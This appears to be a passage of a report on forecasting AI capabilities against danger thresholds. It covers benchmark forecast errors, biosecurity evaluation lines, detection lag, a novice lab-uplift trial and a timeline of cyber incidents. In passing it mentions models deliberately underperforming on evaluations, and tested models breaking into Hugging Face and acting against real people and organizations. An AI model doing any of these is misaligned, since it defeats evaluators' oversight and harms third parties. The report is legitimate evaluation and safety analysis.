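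A change in training methods explains much of the Cybench error. Nearly all the models used to fit the curve came out before reasoning models, and Epoch AI's capability index rose almost twice as fast after reasoning models arrived. The curve forecast a rise from 35% to 66%, a gain of 1.28 logits. Doubling that gain gives about 87%, so a forecaster who had projected both rates of progress would have had a range of 66–87%, which included the actual score.

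The same adjustment makes the SWE-bench Verified forecast worse. Starting from 71.7%, doubling the curve's expected logit gain raises the forecast from 87% to 95%, while the actual score was 81%. A general speed-up steepens every benchmark's logit line, so it can't explain why one forecast was too low and the other too high.

Differences in elicitation better explain that contrast. By early 2025, people had worked much harder to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified than on Cybench, which left more room for easy gains on Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues had noticed this difference, but their curve could not represent it.

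#### Failures of the curve

The Cybench results give no strong reason to reject the logistic shape. The line worked out earlier from the 2025 scores of 35% and 82% reaches 90% in late April 2026, with a 90% interval from the end of December 2025 to the end of December 2026, which includes the February crossing. This is a weak test because it covers only a few months, but it suggests that the dated forecast failed mainly because its slope came from older models.

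The forecast's interval had the same weakness. It came from resampling the models available at the time, which were trained with older methods, so it could not account for the effect of a new training method. The researchers warned that reasoning models could bring faster progress, but the interval did not reflect that possibility.

The compute curve that Zhang and colleagues fitted for mathematics also soon became too low, for models released just after June 2024. A forecaster can tell that a curve's slope or level needs a new estimate when new models keep scoring above it, if only 2% of models should.

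#### Failures of judgement

Other errors came from how people used the trends. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who had placed third in the 2025 survey, forecast what METR's time horizon at 50% success would be at the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that she raised her median to 24 hours because recent progress might be faster. Her 80th percentile was 40 hours. Within weeks, the measured horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12, and she concluded that her forecast was much too conservative.

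Cotra and Todd both knew about the faster trend but gave it only partial weight. That may have been reasonable, since fast trends sometimes end and the new measurement of 12 hours had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. But averaging two possible trends summarizes them poorly when one is probably right, because the average gives a date that neither trend predicts. Giving a date for each trend, with a probability, would have shown the disagreement.

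Forecasters can also overreact to a single jump. Epoch AI's analyst expected a FrontierMath score clearly above 50% by the end of 2025, and later attributed the overestimate partly to giving too much weight to o3, which had raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. Survey participants also overreacted, but less. Their median forecast was about 30% below the final result before o3 and about 10% above it afterwards.

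Some apparent forecasting errors come from mistakes in presentation or from unclear rules. A graph that accompanied *AI 2027* showed the wrong trajectory for coding time horizons. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that actual progress was 66% as fast as the graph showed, but 104% as fast as in a central run of the model the graph was meant to show.

The scenario's forecast for SWE-bench Verified also didn't specify how many attempts a model could make. Lifland and Kokotajlo count a score of 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. *Checking in on AI-2027* gives the same model 80%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 82% in late September. It concludes that the forecast was only about a month late. A commenter objected that the higher scores came from runs in which the model made many attempts in parallel and a separate scoring program picked the best. Even with parallel attempts allowed, the commenter added, progress was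 a third slower than forecast, because the starting score should have used them too. The dispute would not have arisen if the forecast had specified the number of attempts, the version of the test and the computing budget.

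## Turning a danger threshold into a test score

Knowing when benchmark scores will reach 80% helps a developer plan safeguards only if somebody has decided that 80% matters.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) explains why it is hard to decide whether a model has reached a danger threshold. One possible threshold is that a model can help an amateur build a biological weapon in a way that meaningfully increases the harm they could do. Evaluators have to decide how much help is meaningful and which weapons count. They also can't let an amateur try it, so they use proxy tasks, which are safer tasks meant to correlate with the dangerous ability, such as a multiple-choice test on how to synthesize a pathogen.

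### Rule-out and rule-in scores

In May 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 against its threshold for known biological weapons. The model's system card gives several kinds of line:

| Test | Line | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | The experts' average, 22.1% | Above the line |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on at least 27 | 17 |
| Four sets of laboratory biology questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
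| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the threshold out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72%, with five attempts |
| Trial of weapons planning | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable; 5 times is a significant additional risk | 2.53 times |

The line for the Virology Capabilities Test is an expert baseline, which is low on the curve because experts find the test very hard. Anthropic's previous model had already passed that line, so Anthropic called the test saturated, although even o3's 43.8% was far from the maximum. A test can stop being useful for a decision about a threshold long before scores approach 100%.

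The long virology tasks have two thresholds, 50% and 80%, and Anthropic looks for more evidence when a score falls between them. Going from 50% to 80% is a gain of 1.39 logits, so a score whose logit rises by 1 a year spends almost 17 months in that range.

A score above the upper, "rule-in" line is weaker evidence of danger than the name suggests. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, argue that a low score on a biology benchmark is good evidence of low risk, but a high score is highly ambiguous because benchmarks leave out so much of the real work. Anthropic acted on the lower standard when it gave Opus 4 stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the danger threshold. Someone forecasting when safeguards will be due should therefore forecast when models will cross the "rule-out" line, which they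 usually cross first.

For some tests, Anthropic had no threshold score it could defend. One was a set of "creative biology" questions on which Opus 4 averaged 45%, while the test's makers expected human experts to score about 10%. Anthropic compared the result with its previous model's 41% and took the similarity as weak evidence against a large increase in ability. It also warned that models can cross a threshold unnoticed when ability changes gradually, since each model may look much like the one before.

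### The line at 125%

In the planning trial, the danger threshold was higher than the maximum possible score. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans. The control group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. The threshold was five times the control group's average, which would have required a score of 125%.

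Ho and Berg noticed the problem and suggested that the line would make sense if scores could exceed 100%. Forecasting AI Futures concluded that they must be able to. Scores above 100% seem unlikely, given the system card for the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In that card, Anthropic named an average of 80% in the assisted group as the sign of dangerous ability, and the best participant it mentioned scored 91%.

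According to that card, the fivefold threshold came from Anthropic's threat analysis, which had concluded that a fivefold gain in a "real-world" trial would add significant risk. The company then used a similar threshold for written plans. The control group in a real attempt would probably succeed rarely enough for a fivefold gain to be possible, but on a test where scores stop at 100%, that gain is impossible once the control group scores above 20%.

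Anthropic gave an alternative danger threshold, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but didn't define the term. If it means a gain of 80 percentage points, the threshold is a score of 105%, which is also impossible. If it means the 80% average from the earlier card, a group could reach it.

Odds avoid the ceiling. The table converts possible scores for the assisted group, with the control group at 25%.

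| Assisted group's score | Multiple of the control score | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 42% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 63% (Claude Opus 4) | 2.53 | 5.2 |
| 70% | 2.8 | 7 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 12 |
| 100% | 4 | Infinite |
| 125% | 5 | Undefined |

The odds are 0.63/0.37, or 1.70, for Opus 4's group and 0.33 for the control group. The ratio between them is 5.1, or 5.2 using the 63.25% score implied by a gain of exactly 2.53 times. Opus 4 was therefore about halfway to the danger threshold measured by scores, but slightly past a fivefold threshold measured by odds.

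This does not show that Opus 4 was dangerous. The trial graded written plans, not how often real attempts succeed, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. If Claude improved the odds of a real attempt as much as it improved the plans, it would raise a 1% chance of success to about 5%, but nothing in the trial supports that assumption. When success is this rare, the odds and the success rate grow by nearly the same factor. A rise from 1% to 5% multiplies the success rate by 5 and the odds by 5.2.

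The lower line, 2.8 times the control score, was 70%, which is a reachable score. Opus 4 scored below it, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out that the model had reached the danger threshold. That was sensible for a trial this small. If the "± 13%" that Anthropic printed beside both averages is a standard deviation, and each group had nine people, the 95% range for the gain is roughly 1.8 to 3.6 times. The gain also depends on how the answers are marked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about 2.1 times when Anthropic first reported it and 1.53 times under Deloitte's updated marking scheme.

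### Where a threshold falls on the curve

Suppose a dangerous project has ten independent steps that must all succeed. If the threshold is a project success rate of W, each step needs a success rate of W^(1/10). A 50% chance of completing the project therefore requires a 93% success rate on each step.

On a benchmark that tests single steps, the threshold would be a score of 93% only if the benchmark's steps were as hard as the real ones. The table shows the threshold score if the benchmark's steps are equally hard, 2 logits harder, or 2 logits easier.

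| Project success rate at the threshold | Benchmark harder | Equally hard | Benchmark easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 63% | 93% |
| 10% | 34% | 79% | 97% |
| 50% | 65% | 93% | 99% |
| 90% | 93% | 99% | 99.9% |

For the same kind of project, the danger threshold can correspond to almost any score from 19% to 99.9%, depending on the benchmark. On an easy benchmark, that score may be above the effective ceiling. If 5% of the tasks are faulty, the ceiling is about 95%, so an alarm set at 97% would never go off and the evaluator would have to lower it to 92%.

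Retries greatly lower the required success rate. If the person doing the work notices each failure and can try every step twice, a 50% chance of completing the project requires a single-attempt success rate of 74% rather than 93%. The project is also easier than the formula implies if its steps tend to succeed or fail together.

The meaning of a score depends heavily on what it counts, as in Anthropic's first long virology task. The task had 13 subtasks, and success required getting all of them right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7%, but Anthropic's short description doesn't make clear what that percentage measures. If it was the share of attempts with all 13 right, the model got each subtask right about 97% of the time, assuming the subtasks are independent. If it was the average share of subtasks done correctly, the model's chance of getting all 13 right was under 1%, on the same assumption.

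Another way to connect a test to a danger is to ask experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in which experts used Cybench results to estimate probabilities for steps of an attack. In the paper's illustration, an expert learns that a model can solve a Cybench task called "Unbreakable" and raises their estimate of the probability of successfully creating malware by 5%. This makes the judgment explicit, so others can dispute it.

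Expert panels are slow and expensive. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a cheaper version in which a language model answers as different experts and the researchers average its estimates. They checked that the estimates followed task difficulty, moved in the right direction when they changed the attacker or the defenses, and could be compared with trends in human experts' answers. These checks can reveal incoherent estimates, but they can't show whether a 20% probability should have been 5%, because there are hardly any real outcomes to compare it with.

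### Detection lag

Even a well-placed threshold is useful only if tests soon detect that an AI system has crossed it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model the delay in detection in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and estimate a system's level from the most severe test it passes. They assume a system never passes a test above its true level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

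Let y be the system's true level, y* the threshold and r the sensitivity of the tests. If r is constant, the chance that the tests have revealed a crossing is

1 − exp(−r(y − y*))

The probability of detection is zero when the system crosses the threshold and reaches one half when the system is 0.69/r beyond it. If capability rises by one unit a year and r is 1, that takes about eight months. If the tests are a quarter as sensitive (r = 0.25), it takes nearly three years. Where there are no tests, r is zero and capability can rise without making detection any more likely.

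Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated what happens when evaluators can't afford all the tests they need. The simulation uses METR's data on time horizons and works as follows:

1. Every three months from 2025 to 2030, a new AI system appears, with a horizon that doubles about every seven months.
2. A full evaluation covers tasks on which the current system's success rate ranges from 90% down to 10%, so the tasks get longer as systems improve. Doubling the human time a task takes roughly doubles the cost of running it.
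3. If the budget is too small, the evaluators drop the hardest tasks first.
4. Two estimators then judge whether the system has passed a horizon of 2^20 seconds, about 291 hours.

One estimator is the logistic curve that METR uses to measure time horizons. The other is the usual percentage score with more weight on harder tasks. Bova set the danger line at the score a system exactly at the threshold would get on the full evaluation.

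The logistic estimator detected the crossing at about the right time even with large budget cuts. The weighted score worked only with close to a full budget. With less money, it detected the crossing late, and the smaller the budget, the more likely it was to miss the crossing for the whole period.

An example with a fixed set of five tasks shows why. The tasks need 2^18, 2^19, 2^20, 2^21 and 2^22 seconds of human work, and their weights are 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22. Suppose a system's odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. A system at the threshold then succeeds on 80%, 67%, 50%, 33% and 20% of attempts, for a weighted score of 48.5 out of 100. The table shows the effect of dropping tasks while keeping the danger line at 48.5. The last column shows the same for an unweighted percentage, with the line at 50%.

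| Tasks kept | Share of full cost | Weighted score detects | Plain percentage detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 100% | On time | On time |
| The three easiest | 23% | 12 months late | 7 months early |
| The two easiest | 10% | Never | About 10 months early |

Dropping the hardest tasks removes the ones worth the most points, so with two tasks left, even a perfect system scores only 37. The plain percentage is too high instead, because an easier test raises every system's score. The logistic estimator avoids both errors because it accounts for the difficulty of the remaining tasks.

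The evaluators could also correct the weighted score by recalculating the line for the shorter test. In the three-task example, the new line would be 37.1 out of 57, and detection would again be on time on average. Bova keeps the line unchanged because evaluators would regard a test with easier tasks as covering a less serious threat. That is plausible, but it means the lag comes partly from how people interpret the score.

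The simulation also favors the logistic estimator because the simulated systems follow a logistic curve exactly, which real systems may not. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty does not rise evenly with the logarithm of human time, so fitting a curve only to short tasks could give a wrong estimate of success on long ones. Bova's advice to record each task's difficulty still holds, because nobody can correct for a change in the test without that information.

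### What early warning assumes

Developers usually look for precursors, abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic AI risks, have written two papers on what this requires. One of them, *Declare and Justify* (2024), lists assumptions that developers should have to state and defend. The table condenses the list.

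| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every route to harm, including routes that future models open | An attacker or a model finds another |
| A model that fails the proxy task can't do the dangerous task | The dangerous task has an easier solution that the proxy doesn't cover |
| The dangerous ability requires the precursor | The dangerous ability appears first, or both appear together |
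| The gap between them is long enough for a test to fall inside it | One new model crosses the whole gap |
| Evaluators bring out the model's full ability | Better tools or prompts appear later, or the model deliberately underperforms |
| Evaluators track everything that improves models and can forecast its effect | A new training method changes the trend |

Using a test as a proxy for a dangerous task requires assuming that the test is no harder than the task. If it is harder, a model could fail the test and still be able to do the task, so the failure would be falsely reassuring. An easier test would raise alarms early, which may be expensive but is safer.

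Better elicitation can raise a model's score sharply. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a test in which GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. With better tools, it exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% in several. The gain from 5% to 71% is 3.8 logits, equal to nearly four years of progress on a benchmark that rises by 1 logit a year. The paper concludes that tests can give a lower bound on ability but never an upper bound.

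For misuse by people, evaluators need to find only what an attacker could find, not the absolute upper bound of what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this may be possible in principle. But the Google DeepMind researchers say it is still an open question how much effort is enough. The cautious rule would be to try harder than any likely attacker, but they think that probably goes too far.

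Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to stop development when a developer can't justify its assumptions. Forecasters don't need such a strict standard, because a precursor that usually appears before the dangerous capability is still useful evidence. Barnett and Thiergart also wrote that forecasters had no track record. Forecasters now have a short one, and most of their errors were underestimates of progress, which supports the paper's concern about late warnings.

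### Safety buffers and mixed evidence

Developers reply that they allow for these gaps by acting early and by using several kinds of evidence. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" below its main capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. An alert should go off if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google may base the alert on test results, expert opinion and other information. It says it may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress speeds up.

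A buffer in months can be converted to a score. If b is the yearly rise in logits,

alert logit = threshold logit − b × (years needed to prepare + years between tests)

If the danger threshold is a score of 80%, preparation takes six months, tests run every three months and scores rise by 1 logit a year, the alert should be set at 65%. If progress becomes twice as fast, scores will rise from 65% to 80% in four and a half months. Three of those months could pass before the next test, which would leave six weeks to prepare.

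Speed-ups of that size happen. Between November 2025 and February 2026, AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber horizons fell from 8 months to 4.7, which would shorten a six-month buffer to three and a half months. A single model can also cross the whole buffer, which is 0.75 logits wide in the example. One model raised the record on SWE-bench Verified by about 1.3 logits.

Early warning has worked at least once. In February 2025, Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not need the stronger protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, but saw a substantial probability that its next model would. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the company was already preparing them, and they were ready when Opus 4 came out in May. The warning came from a range of tests and expert reports, and no single score would have justified it. Anthropic never established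 that Opus 4 had passed the threshold, only that it could not rule this out. The episode therefore shows that the company had its protections ready in time for that judgment, not that it predicted when the danger would arrive.

A model can also trigger an alert without reaching the critical level. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a record of Google's documentation, reports that this happened with the model's cyberattack capabilities, which is how a buffer should work. But Google's framework allows the company to raise an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if staff judge the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant. This may correct a threshold that was set too low, but it also lets the threshold rise along with the models' capabilities. Publishing each change with the reasons for it would let outsiders tell whether Google was correcting a mistake or just keeping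 the threshold ahead of its models.

Several kinds of evidence help when their errors are independent. Opus 4 scored above the rule-in line on one virology task but far below the line set for the knowledge questions, so relying on either alone would have been a mistake. But general progress raises many scores together. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, and the tests were not enough to show that it was high. Slower laboratory trials did not resolve this, partly because stronger models were available by the time the trials finished. Anthropic wrote that its preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

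Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview saturated many of Anthropic's most objective tests. The company then had to rely more on performance trends, which it called noisy and backward-looking, and on staff impressions, which it called subjective. In June it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but described this as "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

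## Biology: test scores and laboratory results

AI models from mid-2025 took a hard written virology test and also helped beginners in a real laboratory. Forecasters had predicted both results, so biology is a good field for checking whether test scores can be used to estimate when AI gains a dangerous ability.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test contains troubleshooting questions that virologists wrote and reviewed for SecureBio, an organization that works to prevent biological catastrophes. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test therefore measures knowledge relevant to misuse, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. According to the report, 172 of the 279 questions require images.

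Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must identify all the true ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that this and similar tests have 4 to 10 statements per question. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI models and colleagues. Random guessing succeeds about 6% of the time with four statements and less often with more.

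This all-or-nothing marking helps explain the experts' low scores. If a question has six statements and each judgment is independent, someone who judges 78% of statements correctly gets about 23% of questions right. Raising the accuracy per statement to 87% nearly doubles the score, to about 43%.

Those two scores are close to the real ones, which were 22.1% for expert virologists in their own specialties and 43.8% for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. The model outscored 94% of the experts, and its odds of answering a question correctly were 2.7 times the average expert's, a gap of 1.0 logits.

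o3's score mattered because it was higher than the experts', even though o3 still failed more than half the test. One of the designers of a later laboratory trial explains in a post for METR (2026) that developers could cite models' below-expert scores on biology tests as evidence that the risk was low until models outscored the experts.

By late 2026, models still hadn't saturated the test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports a score of about 61% for OpenAI's newest model, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. The model did equally well on a revised version of the test that makes shortcuts harder. It scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on both versions but did worse on two other biology tests, and SecureBio saw no step change in ability. These scores exclude questions the model refused to answer and come from a version with some safeguards switched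 off, so ordinary users would get less help.

The score rose from 43.8% to 61% in 19 months, a gain of 0.70 logits, or 0.44 a year. If it kept rising at that rate in logits, it would reach 90% around November 2030, more than five years after o3's result. Sampling error alone means the date could fall anywhere from mid-2029 to mid-2034. A developer who waited for saturation before preparing safeguards would have started years too late for the decisions developers made in 2025.

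### When forecasters expected this

A few months before o3's release, 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters predicted when AI would match a top team of virologists on the test. The threshold was the score of the best of five teams, which is higher than the 22.1% average. Most participants expected AI to reach it after 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute and SecureBio then found that o3 had reached it in April 2025, more than five years earlier than the typical forecast.

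Participants also estimated the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They gave a baseline estimate, then further estimates assuming that AI had reached various levels of ability by early 2026. The table shows the medians; the superforecasters' figures are those reported by Forecasting AI Futures.

| Assumption | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
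| Baseline | 0.3% | 0.38% |
| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Trials show AI helping non-experts to make influenza virus and obtain restricted DNA, and AI writes plausible attack plans | 2.3% | 3% |

The experts' estimate rose fivefold for the test result, while the superforecasters' did not quite double. The superforecasters' estimate rose nearly eightfold for the results in the last row, so they evidently saw a high test score as much weaker evidence of danger than successful trials with people.

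Once AI had matched the top team, forecasters did not seem to raise their estimates by nearly as much as the experts had said they would. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists at least four months after o3's release. The respondents' median estimate of the risk for 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the earlier experts' baseline. This suggests caution about forecasts of the form "if a model passes this test, the risk will be five times higher," though it doesn't prove that the earlier estimates were wrong, because the participants were different and developers had added safeguards in the meantime.

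### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much AI models could help beginners in a laboratory. The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June 26 to August 22, 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. After four hours of training in how to use AI models, 77 were randomly assigned to work with AI and the internet, and 76 with the internet alone.

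The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. GPT-5 became available for the last two weeks. Participants worked alone for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

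The five tasks started with accurate pipetting and ended with measuring RNA. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing all three.

| Outcome | AI group | Internet group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
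| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, participants who met the attendance standard | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core tasks, so the first ratio is very uncertain. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It can't rule out that AI doubled the success rate.

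The last row pools results across tasks to reduce this uncertainty, and gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps on a typical task. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

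Forecasters had expected a much larger difference. The table shows the median predictions that Parry and colleagues collected before the results were known.

| | Internet group | AI group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecasters mainly underestimated how hard the work is for beginners. Even if AI multiplied the internet group's success rate by 2.62, the top of the interval, only 17% of the AI group would have succeeded, below the predicted 27%. But the forecasters' predictions of how much AI would multiply the success rate all lie inside the trial's interval. The virologists overestimated the success rates the most, yet their predicted ratio is the closest to the pooled estimate.

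Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Forecasters therefore expected the test result years later than it came and overestimated how much the models that achieved it would help in the laboratory.

### Why the test and the laboratory disagree

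Zhang, Knight and colleagues compared novices using AI models from the same period with novices using only the internet on written and computer-based biology problems, including questions from the virology test. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Only ten people did the written tests, but the effect is so large that chance is an unlikely explanation.

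The two studies measured different things, so their ratios aren't directly comparable. A fourfold gain on a written test doesn't necessarily mean a fourfold gain in the laboratory.

One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing and watching. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Experienced scientists may face a similar limit. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

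But tacit knowledge may be a weaker barrier than many people assume. More than half of the internet group grew cells successfully, which the researchers had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals shouldn't rely on attackers' inexperience.

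Another explanation is that novices used the models badly. In the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, models working alone often outscored novices who used them. Novices may not know what to ask or how to recognize a wrong answer. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. However, participants who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped.

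The models also gave wrong advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalyzed the DNA task using chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Participants first had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that most failures happened during the lab work.

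Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 people had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Among them, the success rate in the practical work was up to 12 in 29, or 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work.

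According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. This is a good reason to expect newer models to help more, but it is indirect evidence, and no one seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected the AI group to have a 7% success rate if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Given the forecasters' record on test scores, these forecasts could easily be too low.

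### Declared thresholds and their dates

Developers had to decide on safeguards before the trial results came out. Anthropic activated its stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution in May 2025. OpenAI had written in April that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. When it released GPT-5 in August, it treated the model as High, also as a precaution. In a statement quoted by Forecasting AI Futures, it acknowledged lacking "definitive evidence" that the model could give a novice that kind of help.

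The median forecaster in the AI Digest survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI's risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high in 2025, and it did. Epoch AI found that many participants had doubted that models could help novices much. It concluded that these participants were wrong, because GPT-5.2 seemed to have met OpenAI's standard.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Events with a 30% chance happen quite often, and OpenAI revised its framework in April, while the question was still open. The question was also about a company's decision, so someone who correctly predicted the laboratory trial's results might well have wrongly expected the rating to stay at medium.

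By September 2026, Anthropic had become more definite. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company judged that the model *could* meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of the higher threshold, for novel weapons. Three weeks later, it reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 explains that the model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold.

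In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would reveal a step change in advance. For example, in the DNA task, choosing the wrong materials ruined the attempt however well the person did the lab work. A model that stopped making that one mistake could raise the success rate sharply while its score on a broad knowledge test barely changed.

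The main dates for known weapons are far apart:

| Date | Event | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 matches the best team of virologists | Test score |
| May 2025 | Anthropic can't rule out that Opus 4 has reached its threshold | Precautionary declaration |
| June to August 2025 | Novices with AI do no better on the core laboratory tasks | Randomized trial |
| August 2025 | OpenAI treats GPT-5 as High | Precautionary declaration |
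| September 2026 | Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 can meaningfully help novices | Declaration of capability |
| About November 2030 | The virology test reaches 90% | Extrapolation |

None of these is the date on which AI first gave novices dangerous help. That date depends partly on how much help counts as dangerous. If a 1.3-fold improvement is enough, the models of mid-2025 may already have provided it. They almost certainly did not provide a fivefold improvement on the tasks in this trial, which left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the steps into one project. Anthropic treated a fivefold gain as a significant additional risk in its trial of written weapons plans.

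A company planning its safeguards needs to forecast when it will declare that a model has reached a threshold, because that declaration triggers its commitments. The declaration depends on how cautious the company is and how it words the threshold, as well as on what the model can do. Anthropic, for example, reworded its threshold for novel weapons in 2026. Someone estimating the chance of an attack needs to know when AI reaches the capability itself, and only repeated trials with people can narrow that date down.

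The METR post recommends running such trials about every six months. The 2025 trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million the post gives for LAB-Bench, a widely used set of biology questions. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and its results appeared six months after it ended. Even with regular trials, developers would therefore learn only afterwards when models had reached a capability, and they would still need to have safeguards ready before the results arrived.

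## Cyber: saturated tests and attacks on real systems

Cybench, a leading cybersecurity test made up of 40 hacking challenges, saturated in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 passed 90%. Most of the evidence of dangerous ability came over the next ten months. In biology, by contrast, developers declared that models had reached danger thresholds while the virology test was still far from saturated.

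| 2026 | Event | Months after Cybench passed 90% |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations | 2 |
| July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face during a test | 5 |
| August 4 | AISI discloses that models it was testing acted against real people and organizations | 6 |
| September 1 | OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra Critical | 7 |
| September onward | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sees a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks | 7 |
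| December 1 | AISI reports that two models have solved its hardest simulated network | 10 |

These gaps are approximate, because most of the dates record when an organization decided or announced something. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that solved AISI's hardest network, on September 3, so the ability existed by then, no more than about seven months after Cybench passed 90%.

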